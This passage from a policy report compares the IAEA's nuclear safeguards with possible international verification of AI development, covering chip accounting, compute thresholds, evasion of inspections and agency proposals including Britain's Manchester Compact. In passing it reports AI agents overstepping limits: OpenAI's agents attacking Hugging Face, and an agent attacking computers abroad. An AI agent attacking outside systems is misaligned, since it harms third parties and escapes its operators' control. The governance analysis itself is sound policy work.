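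The jurisdiction objection is therefore weak against requiring developers with a substantial business in Britain to report incidents, hand over documents and allow testing before sale. Complying would cost them much less than the British market is worth, and courts can enforce these duties against their property in Britain. The objection is stronger against rules that impose long delays or expensive changes, because a company may prefer to offer Britain an inferior product. It applies almost in full to open-weight models from companies with no presence in Britain, and to training and internal use abroad. Only the government of the country where a laboratory is located can send in inspectors without the developer's consent.

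## How the International Atomic Energy Agency works, and which parts fit AI

Nearly every country has agreed by treaty to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, into nuclear sites on its territory. People who want similar checks on AI often cite the agency as a model. But it has fewer powers than its reputation suggests, and governments gave it some of the most useful ones only after a serious failure.

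### The bargain behind the inspections

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would help countries use nuclear technology peacefully. Its founding treaty, the Statute, came into force in 1957 and allows the IAEA to supply nuclear material and equipment, train scientists and help to arrange finance for civilian projects. A country that accepts this help promises not to use it for any military purpose and lets inspectors check.

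The inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for the material, and to anyone who works with it. At first, this access covered only projects that the IAEA had assisted or that governments had asked it to check. A country that built a reactor without the IAEA's help could keep the inspectors out.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, closed most of this gap. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. In return, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) summarises it, the countries that already had them promised to share peaceful technology and pursue disarmament. By May 2023, 182 states had concluded the comprehensive agreements that put the inspections into practice, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*.

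A Board of 35 governments oversees the IAEA. The Statute reserves some seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the rest by region. The Board takes most decisions by simple majority, and no country has a veto. A director general runs the staff, who must not take instructions from any government.

### How safeguards work

The IAEA's checks are called **safeguards**. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes them in detail. Baker did the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, with support from Jade Leung, who later joined the AI Security Institute.

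A state first declares its nuclear facilities and the material in each. It makes the operators keep accounts of this material and sends the figures to the IAEA. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships out 180 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If inspectors find only 512 kg, somebody has to explain the missing 8 kg.

The IAEA defines a **significant quantity** as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear bomb, allowing for losses in processing. The figure is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) quotes the common reading of the term as roughly enough for one bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki. According to Baker, some critics think a skilled bomb-maker would need only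 between an eighth and a half of these amounts.

Inspectors count and weigh containers, send samples to laboratories, and leave behind cameras and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. They measure a random selection precisely instead of measuring everything. For the most sensitive material, they aim for at least a 90% chance of detecting a diversion. They typically visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA's verification budget for 2022 was about $150 million, which is fairly cheap by the standards of international security.

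If a state's figures are inconsistent, the IAEA asks the state to explain, measures again or requests a special inspection. Inspectors report a breach to the director general, who passes it to the Board. The Board tells the state to remedy the breach and reports it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The Board can also report a state whose accounts the inspectors cannot verify, even without proof that the state is making a bomb. Baker notes that in practice it seems to report only fairly clear and serious cases.

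The Board can cut off the IAEA's assistance and ask for the return of material and equipment. A persistent offender can also lose its membership rights. These are weak penalties for a government that badly wants nuclear weapons. Anything stronger, such as sanctions, is up to the Security Council or individual countries.

### Iraq's hidden programme

In the 1980s Iraq had a comprehensive agreement and regular inspections while it was secretly working on a bomb. Some of the work went on in buildings next to ones inspectors were visiting, according to the *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, a history of the reforms that followed. The IAEA uncovered the programme only in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to accept much more intrusive searches. David Kay, who led some of them, told the US Senate that Iraq had been 12 to 18 months from having enough material for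 a bomb.

The inspectors had concentrated on what Iraq declared, and Iraq had not declared the secret work. Baker lists several likely reasons why the negotiators had designed the system this way: they expected intelligence agencies to find and report any secret plant, they thought such a plant would be too difficult for most countries to build, and they thought governments would never let inspectors search wherever they liked.

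The IAEA could correct some of this under its existing agreements. It began to use satellite images and environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and test the cloth for traces of nuclear material. According to a US Department of Energy timeline, the Board confirmed in 1995 that inspectors should check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct.

Other changes needed new legal powers. In May 1997 the Board approved a model **Additional Protocol**, which states can add to their agreements. A state that adopts it must report on its whole nuclear industry, from mines to waste, and let inspectors visit other places at short notice to settle doubts. According to the IAEA's *Additional Protocol*, 141 states had a protocol in force by March 2023. The rest can still keep inspectors away from anything they have not declared. Nuclear Engineering International's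 *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that for 31 states without a protocol, the IAEA could conclude only that the *declared* material was in peaceful use in 2024.

Even with a protocol, inspectors rely mostly on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look. An AI agency would probably need such tips too. If it checked only the data centres that governments declared, it would repeat the IAEA's mistake of checking only declared sites in Iraq, which almost let the country build a nuclear bomb.

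### What happens when a state refuses

North Korea shows that inspectors can catch a state cheating and still fail to stop it. In 1992 the first inspectors found that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to see two waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's Board reported it to the Security Council, which urged it to cooperate but imposed no penalty. A deal with the United States froze the programme in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and, in 2006, tested a bomb.

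Iran stayed in the treaty but limited what inspectors could see. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and years of sanctions led to a 2015 deal that allowed unusually thorough inspections. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually reduced the inspectors' access. The inspectors nevertheless found uranium particles at three sites that Iran had not declared and struggled to explain.

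In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations for the first time in almost twenty years. Iran then had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contained roughly 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Israel attacked the day after the vote, the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites nine days later, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. The inspectors could no longer confirm where the uranium was.

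Safeguards have nevertheless achieved a good deal. Baker (2023) found no case in which a state had diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. States that wanted a bomb built secret plants instead, which cost more and took longer. But an inspector's finding only helps if other governments agree on how to respond.

### Who licenses reactors

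National regulators, not the IAEA, license nuclear reactors. Britain's regulator is the Office for Nuclear Regulation, a statutory body funded mostly by charges on the industry. In May 2024 it granted a licence for the Sizewell C power station in Suffolk. It attaches conditions to each licence, inspects the site throughout its life, and can order the operator to stop work. The IAEA writes safety standards and sends experts to countries that invite them, but it cannot close an unsafe reactor in any country.

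The IAEA also depends on national bodies for its figures. British operators report their nuclear material to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which passes the accounts to the IAEA. An AI agency would need national bodies to collect reports from developers and data centres in the same way. The AI Security Institute would need new legal powers to do this in Britain.

An international agency would be even less suited to the detailed decisions in the Tarn example, such as whether a model's filters are good enough or whether 200 agents may work on a company's own software. It would have to make these decisions for every developer in the world, under many legal systems, and would have no court to enforce them. It could more realistically check that each national regulator existed, had the agreed powers and used them.

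### The states that inspect themselves

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: Britain, the United States, China, France and Russia. None of them has to accept safeguards, but all five have done so voluntarily for some or all of their civilian activities. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *IAEA safeguards* explains that Britain offers its civil material and facilities, from which the IAEA selects what to inspect. The five states' offers, which do not cover weapons, were meant to reassure other countries that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage.

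If an AI agency copied this arrangement, the exempt countries would presumably be the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. Inspectors could visit data centres in Norway but would need an invitation to see one in Texas. The nuclear exemption was at least a concession made to stop dozens of other countries from getting the bomb, whereas the main danger in AI comes from the countries that would be exempt.

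The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better precedent for inspecting a great power. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and its successors on long-range ones, each side told the other where its missiles were and let the other's inspectors count them. The treaties allowed between 10 and 28 inspections a year. The host could put soft covers over the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Attitudes to inspection can change in either direction. The Soviet Union rejected all such visits in the early 1970s because it feared spies, but accepted them about fifteen years later. Russia suspended its part in the last of these treaties in 2023.

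### What inspectors would count

The IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium because obtaining them is the hardest part of making a bomb, and because they are rare and give off radiation. The nearest equivalent in AI is the specialised chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that anyone can copy data and algorithms, but large collections of chips are visible, sellers can refuse to supply them, and their work can be measured in operations. The supply chain is also narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them.

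New chips would be fairly easy to record as they leave the factory, but existing ones are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but found the buildings for only about 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the others, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. An agency could do much better than Epoch if owners had to report to it, because Epoch had to rely on public sources.

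An agency could count data centres, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer to track chips, partly because a developer can spread one training run over several buildings. Inspectors would still need to know where the buildings are to find the chips. A rule would probably apply to the training run itself, which nobody can see from outside, so inspectors would have to work out from the chips' records whether a run had taken place.

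The significant quantity is the hardest part of nuclear accounting to copy for AI. Physics determines roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, so the IAEA has been able to use the same figure of 8 kg for decades, but the amount of computing needed to build a dangerous model is not fixed.

### A run of 10²⁷ operations

Two of the draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations. That is ten times California's threshold. Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is about 40% of an H100's full speed. The run would take

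10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹² chip-seconds.

There are 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds in 100 days. To finish in that time, the developer would need

2.5 × 10¹² ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 290,000 chips.

At roughly one kilowatt each, 290,000 chips would use 290 megawatts, about as much as a small power station produces, and a developer could hardly hide that. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 chips of this kind, because of their large cooling equipment. A data centre a tenth of that size needs only the sort of cooling found on a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container.

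A lower limit would be much harder to police.

| Size of training run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | Would satellites find an undisguised site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 290,000 | 290 MW | Yes |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 MW | Yes |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 2.9 MW | Probably not |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.29 MW | No |

One of the draft agreements sets its ban at 10²⁴, so it would have to rely almost entirely on chip records, informers and spies. Even the figure of 10,000 chips is uncertain, because it comes from a single study, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a government deliberately concealing a site might hide between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

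A developer could also use fewer chips for longer. But with 10,000 chips, a run of 10²⁷ operations would last almost eight years, and the model would be out of date by the end. Newer chips are a bigger problem for inspectors, because a developer whose chips are four times as fast needs only a quarter as many.

### Checking what the chips have done

Inspectors could check a declared list of chips with methods they already have. They could visit the data centre, read the serial numbers, and leave cameras and seals to show whether anybody moves the equipment. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes on-site inspection as established but invasive, and suggests video inspections as a less intrusive alternative. Governments might not want to reveal where their data centres are, though Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they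 based their nuclear weapons.

It is harder to find out what the chips have been used for. Scher and Thiergart describe **compute accounting**, which resembles the plutonium accounts but tracks chip-hours. A data centre records every job. Inspectors check the record, perhaps by rerunning some of the jobs on computers that both sides trust, and the owner shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

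The accounts will never balance perfectly. Suppose a site with 300,000 chips can explain 97% of what they did in 100 days. The missing 3% is 900,000 chip-days, which is enough for

900,000 × 86,400 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is only 3% of a 10²⁷ limit, so inspectors could be confident that the site had kept to it. But the same amount is three times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, so the records could not prove that the site had kept to a limit that low.

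Inspectors would also need to know that the records were accurate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to check. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as their power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. An agency could start using the human sources fairly soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government that intimidates its engineers. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the technical checks until researchers have made substantial progress.

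Some of that research is under way. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record a coded fingerprint of all the data that enters and leaves a data centre. The owner must later show that the declared work matches the fingerprints, but inspectors do not have to read the data. The method cannot find undeclared data centres. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use when the owner cooperates, but that nobody has systematically tested it against an owner trying to fool it.

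A tamper-resistant meter inside each chip might be the most useful device for a treaty. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and another four years to get it into enough chips. If they had started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper came out, the meters would become widespread sometime between late 2031 and spring 2034. By then China may be making its own advanced chips, and the narrow supply chain that makes the plan possible may have widened.

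Ansari argues, sensibly, that such a meter does not have to be tamper-proof. The IAEA's seals can be broken too, but inspectors can tell when they have been. A government could probably tamper with a few chips in a laboratory, but tampering with 290,000 without leaving traces would be extremely difficult.

Until better verification methods exist, a treaty could require owners to turn off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors would make sure that they stayed off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes this rule in a draft treaty. The rule would work with today's technology, but it would leave very expensive equipment idle, so governments would probably agree to it only if they were badly frightened.

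All these methods can show how much computing a developer used, but not whether the resulting model is dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with the work of arms inspectors, who take physical measurements that other experts can check against objective standards. AI has no comparable method for detecting harm in advance. An agency could borrow testers from bodies such as the AI Security Institute to measure a model's hacking ability, but governments would have to agree on the tests.

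### What chip counting misses

Better training methods would gradually undermine a fixed limit, as they would a compute threshold in a British law. If better methods halve the computing needed each year, a model that takes 290,000 chips to train today will take about 9,000 in five years, too few for satellites to detect reliably. The agency could keep lowering the limit, but it would then have to inspect many more sites, including those of universities and ordinary businesses.

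Much of a model's ability can also come from later training. Ansari cites research showing that **fine-tuning**, the further training of a finished model for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in the original training. For a model that took 10²⁷ operations, fine-tuning would typically take fewer than 10²⁵, which 2,900 chips could do in 100 days. Somebody could download a harmless open-weight model and train it to do something dangerous on a cluster too small for inspectors to notice.

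A more fundamental difference is that model weights can be copied. Nuclear accounting works because plutonium can't be, so a thief who takes 8 kg leaves the store 8 kg short. Someone can steal a model's weights by copying them, which leaves the original and every chip in place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could check whether a company protects its weights properly, but they could never prove that no copy exists.

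Chip counting also reveals little about how a company uses a finished model. A limit on training would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, for example. A model can also become more capable without further training if it has more computing time for each problem. An inspector could see that the chips were busy but might not be able to tell a dangerous agent from one that answers customers' emails. National regulators would be responsible for rules on monitoring agents and restricting their internet access.

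Spreading training over many small sites is less of a worry for now. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents, but these are tiny compared with frontier models. If the method becomes able to train frontier models, satellites will be much less useful, and inspectors will depend even more on knowing who has bought the chips.

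Chip counting is therefore best suited to enforcing a limit on the largest new training runs over the next few years. It could also support a treaty requiring governments to test the models these runs produce before release, because it would reveal runs that developers had not reported. It would do little about models that already exist.

### Rewards and penalties

The IAEA could offer its members reactors, fuel and training. An AI agency would also need to offer something, because most countries have no frontier developers and would gain little from being inspected. It could promise them access to the best models, but this is worth less when they can download open-weight models that are only a few months behind. Chips would be a better reward, because every country wants them, only a handful of companies supply them, and those companies' governments could block sales to a country that kept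 inspectors out.

That threat would work much better on a small country than on the United States, which controls much of the supply, or on China, which is trying to make its own. Either could also veto any Security Council penalty. If the agency caught one of them in a serious breach, it could publish the evidence, and the other could stop complying with the agreement. The missile treaties had no stronger penalty than that, and for many years both sides mostly kept to them.

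Some proposals would let an international body switch off chips remotely. Ansari notes that the IAEA has never had such a power over nuclear plants, and that countries that import chips would see it as a threat to their sovereignty. Requiring several governments to approve each shutdown would make abuse less likely but shutdowns slower. North Korea tested its bomb fourteen years after inspectors first caught it lying, but if monthly inspections caught a 100-day AI training run after 30 days, governments would have only 70 days to agree on a response before the run finished.

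An AI agency would not need all its powers at once. The IAEA's first safeguards system covered only research reactors, and Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. Governments could start with a register of the largest groups of chips and a duty to report serious incidents. They should also let the agency's board approve new inspection methods without asking every parliament to ratify them. After the discovery in Iraq, the IAEA could adopt environmental sampling within a few years because its existing agreements already allowed it. By contrast, more than 25 years after the Board approved the Additional Protocol, dozens of countries still did not have one in force.

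## Proposals for an international AI agency and Britain's part in them

Since 2023, companies, politicians and researchers have proposed many versions of an IAEA for AI, and some would have given Britain a leading role. No government has agreed to an agency that could inspect developers. The Manchester Compact, the agreement Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to reach in 2027, is much weaker than most of these proposals, but it is the only one the leader of a large economy is now promoting.

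### The proposals of 2023

The best-known proposal came from OpenAI, which would itself have been subject to inspection. In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most advanced projects. The agency would cover any project above a certain level of ability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they used their models. Before the agency existed, companies would adopt some of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then put them into law.

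The essay left out most of what diplomats would argue about, including who would vote, where the agency would be based, and what it could do if a state refused an inspection. In May 2025 Altman told American senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous", but in February 2026 he told a summit in Delhi that the world might need something like the IAEA. These statements are not quite contradictory, because an agency could inspect laboratories without approving every product. Still, a company's support for an agency in principle shows little about which powers it would accept.

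In June 2023 Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, proposed a British laboratory called Sentinel. It would study and test advanced AI, and eventually serve as the "brain" of both a British regulator and an international one similar to the IAEA. They reasoned that nobody yet knew how to control advanced AI, so a regulator would need researchers working alongside it. Britain has since built much of that laboratory as the AI Security Institute, but neither regulator exists.

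The same month, newspapers reported that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted an international AI agency headquartered in London and would raise the idea with President Biden. On his trip to Washington he instead announced a summit. Shortly before it opened, Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) predicted that neither the summit nor the new Institute would deliver an international regulatory framework, though both could be important first steps. The prediction was correct. At Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that promised cooperation but created no agency.

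A London headquarters would have brought jobs and prestige but little control. Austria hosts the IAEA but has no special say over its inspections. Austria was neutral in the Cold War, which helped make Vienna acceptable to both superpowers. Britain is one of America's closest military allies, so China might well prefer Geneva or Singapore.

### Treaties against superintelligence

Some later plans are much stricter. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) would stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Each country would first set up a regulator to license developers. A treaty would then create an international commission to set limits on computing power, a tribunal to settle disputes, and a joint laboratory to research advanced AI safely. The commission would leave most of the licensing to national regulators, so the plan divides the work between national and international bodies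 much as it is divided in nuclear safety.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* starts with the United States and China, which would lead a coalition to restrict large training runs and dangerous research. That is sensible, because a ban that either country ignored would fail, but it means Britain could not start the process.

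Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested in February 2025 that the world might combine a joint research centre with an agency like the IAEA to monitor unsafe projects elsewhere. In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on **red lines**, uses and behaviours of AI that no country would permit. With less than a month left, governments have not agreed on any. They could agree on red lines without first creating an agency, but somebody would have to check that countries respected them.

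### What the UN and China have set up

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in June 2023 that he favoured an agency inspired by the IAEA. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the experts he appointed to study the question, instead recommended a scientific panel, a regular meeting of governments and a small UN office. It added that states might need a stronger body, with powers to verify and enforce, if the risks became more serious.

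The UN General Assembly created a panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel has 40 members and summarises research for governments, but it cannot tell them what to do. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the Dialogue's first meeting, which diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every UN member can take part, which gives the Dialogue a legitimacy that a meeting of only rich countries lacks, but also makes agreement on anything demanding very unlikely.

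China founded its own organisation ten days later. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). The United States did not sign. When China proposed the organisation in 2025, it spoke mainly of sharing the benefits of AI and coordinating rules. An organisation for sharing technology might one day add inspections, as the IAEA did, but nothing suggests that China intended this one to inspect Chinese laboratories.

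### What each kind of institution would do

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023) is a useful guide to the choices because it begins with the jobs that need doing. Its contributors included researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They described four institutions:

- a commission of experts, to establish what scientists agree on about the risks and opportunities of AI
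- a governance organisation, to set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor whether they do
- a partnership between governments and companies, to develop advanced AI and give poorer countries access to it
- a safety project, to give leading researchers the computing power and access to models they need

Only the governance organisation resembles the inspection side of the IAEA. The partnership resembles the agency's older job of spreading nuclear technology and has a similar drawback, because hackers in a poor country could misuse a model provided to help its hospitals. Ho and colleagues worried that a safety project might draw researchers away from the companies where they could do the most good, and that companies might not trust it with their models.

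**Scientific panels** are the easiest institutions to create. Governments can accept a panel's findings without promising to act on them, and a shared account of the evidence makes later negotiations simpler. But a panel that relies on published research will always learn of developments late. The AI Security Institute's staff can spend a week with an unreleased model and learn things that the UN panel would probably read about months later.

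A **joint laboratory** would do its own research. The idea is often called a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments have shared since 1954. A chapter by Elliot Jones in *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024) discusses what such an organisation might work on. If it built frontier models, cost would be a serious obstacle. CERN spends well over a billion Swiss francs a year, which would pay for only a small part of one large AI data centre. The laboratory might also add another competitor to the race its founders wanted to slow. A laboratory that worked only on safety would be cheaper, but would depend on companies for access to the best models.

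Another possibility is to inspect governments instead of companies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries. It would set minimum standards and check whether each country's regulator applied them. Members would refuse to import products that contained AI from an uncertified country, and could stop exporting advanced chips to it. The scheme would not cover military AI.

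Aviation already works roughly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, writes safety standards and audits the national authorities that license airlines. In June 2015 it publicly warned that Thailand had not fixed serious weaknesses in its oversight. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand set up a new civil aviation authority that October, and the agency withdrew its warning two years later. The agency could not ground aircraft, but other countries could restrict their own airspace, which mattered to Thailand because it needed the tourists.

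Certification suits AI because it would leave national regulators to judge individual models. The international body's auditors would check whether each regulator had enough powers and staff and used them. Britain would fail this audit today because it has no such regulator. The EU might pass, although its AI Office is short of staff.

The trade penalty would work much less well against a country that everybody depends on. Japan could easily turn away a few Thai airlines, but if the United States refused to be certified, British importers would have to give up most American software, and no British government would do that to enforce an audit. Trager and colleagues' scheme could therefore discipline small and medium-sized countries, but it would need American consent to cover most frontier AI.

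| Proposal | Members | Main powers | Role of national regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agency | Not specified | Inspect, audit and restrict developers | Could apply the rules first |
| Sentinel | Britain, later with partners | Research and testing | Would rely on it for expertise |
| ControlAI's treaty | States that sign | Limit computing power, settle disputes | License developers |
| Trager and colleagues' certification | Countries that pass an audit | Audit governments; members restrict trade with the rest | License and inspect developers |
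| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | None | No formal role |

Finally, a club of willing states could agree on standards without waiting for everyone else. Burnham's precedent for this is Britain's role in the financial crisis. *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) quotes him recalling that Britain "brought together the world's leading economies" when the crisis hit. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, reports that he hopes to follow the example of Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20.

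G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board at the London summit Brown hosted in April 2009. The board has a small staff in Basel, is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone. Its members promise to apply common standards through their own regulators, and they review one another's progress. Governments could set up a similar body for AI within months, whereas an agency with inspectors would take years.

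The financial example also shows how such promises weaken. After the financial crisis, the G20 endorsed new rules on how much capital banks must hold. Britain has postponed the last of them until January 2027, partly to see what the United States would do. Neither country broke a treaty by delaying, and each could give reasons. The bank rules at least had experienced national regulators to apply them, whereas most G20 countries have no equivalent for frontier AI.

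### The Manchester Compact

Burnham first told other leaders about his plan in New York. On 21 September 2026 he had called Britain a potential "honest broker" because of its technical expertise and its relationships with the EU, the United States and China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, citing Politico). Ritchie and colleagues described Britain in 2025 as a global leader in coordinating AI safety efforts, and Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argues that the Institute gives the country international standing "that capital cannot buy".

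Addressing the UN General Assembly the next evening, Burnham (2026), in *PM speech at UNGA*, called for enough ambition "to renew the UN for our times", but he proposed to deal with AI through the G20. According to Stan (2026), in *Rise to this moment*, he wanted a single set of global principles and standards, and said elected governments should make the fundamental decisions about AI. In the same speech he announced an AI defence partnership with the United States. That may be good for British security, but it will probably make it harder for China to see Britain as an honest broker.

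The G20 is a reasonable choice. It includes the United States, China, the EU and India, and is small enough to negotiate a text. But Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, is not a member, and China would presumably block an invitation. The IAEA has had the same problem for decades, and inspects Taiwan's reactors under an arrangement that also involves the United States. An AI agreement that tracked chips would need a similar workaround.

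On 30 November Burnham gave the Liaison Committee his four principles:

1. People keep control of AI at every level, can tell when it is going wrong, and can intervene.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents rapidly.
3. Independent experts can check how well developers manage the risks.
4. AI is a force for good, and developers keep dangerous models out of the hands of bad actors.

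The second and third principles describe things an official could check. The first is more of an aim, since the Institute's own directors doubt that present techniques will keep much more capable systems under control. The fourth could cause an argument. In Byrne's transcript, it is that developers should concentrate models "in the hands of good actors", which sounds hostile to open-weight models. Chinese companies publish many of these, and poorer countries rely on them.

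Placing the independent experts inside the laboratories, as Burnham suggested, has good precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and usually moves them after a few years so that they do not grow too close to the operator. But an Act of Congress lets those inspectors go where they like, while an expert invited by a company must ask for access. The third principle therefore needs a national regulator, or at least a national law, in each country where developers work.

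The principles need detail before anybody can apply them. The Prime Minister's Office gave the Institute about two weeks, until the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December, to publish standards for discussion. Useful standards would define an incident, set a deadline for reporting it, and specify who receives the report and what an outside expert may see. According to Enikos, Britain's first task in the G20 will be to get agreement on technical standards. Engineers from rival countries can sometimes agree on these when their governments cannot agree on a treaty.

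The Compact would include some of what the IAEA does:

| IAEA function | What Burnham has proposed |
|---|---|
| Common standards | Yes. The Institute is to publish a first version |
| Reports of accidents | Yes, from developers, with no deadline yet |
| Technical help for members | Yes. Britain has offered other countries the Institute's expertise |
| Independent inspection | Partly. Experts would check developers, but he has announced no right of entry |
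| Declarations by governments | No |
| Accounts of sensitive material | No. He has not proposed a register of chips or training runs |
| A board that can find a member in breach | No |
| A treaty | No. G20 agreements are political promises |

The missing functions are mostly those that would let countries catch each other cheating. Without declarations or a register of chips, nobody could tell whether a government was hiding a project. An agreement to be open about risks would still help a developer that wants to behave well but fears that its rivals will not, though it would do much less against a government intent on deceiving the others.

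Incident reporting could become binding sooner than the other proposals. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. Five months after the explosion, the IAEA's members adopted a convention that requires countries to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them across a border. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed it. A similar convention for AI would require a government to warn others quickly when an agent from one of its laboratories attacked computers abroad. It would have helped Australia in the summer of 2026. Governments would first have to make their own developers report such incidents to them, because otherwise they might not know about an attack in time to warn anyone.

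MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for evidence on an international convention during their inquiry. Britain has already signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not cover national security and has no inspectors. Negotiating it took about two years, so a more demanding convention might not be ready before 2030 if talks began at the Manchester summit in November 2027.

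### What Washington wants

The Trump administration has consistently opposed international AI institutions. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Donald Trump's technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. A year later, before a G20 ministers' meeting in North Carolina, American officials asked the other members not to create any new international bodies. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, notes that Canada planned to argue for more attention to public trust and safety.

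The Americans largely succeeded. According to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*, the ministers produced a set of "Carolina Principles" and an "AI Prosperity Compact" to support training and partnerships with business. They issued a consensus statement on 2 September, and the Washington Examiner lists Britain, China and the EU among those represented. Burnham called for global standards less than three weeks later. His call does not contradict the statement, because standards do not require a new institution, which may be one reason the Compact does not include one.

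On 22 September, hours before Burnham spoke at the UN, Trump told the same assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI. American officials have some good arguments. Most of the companies that an agency would inspect are American, so the United States would bear most of the cost and risk. Foreign inspectors could steal secrets worth billions of dollars. A board that gave each country one vote could let countries with no AI industry slow down a country that has one. Kratsios also argued in North Carolina that policymakers should not treat every new technology as a unique problem, which is fair where existing laws work.

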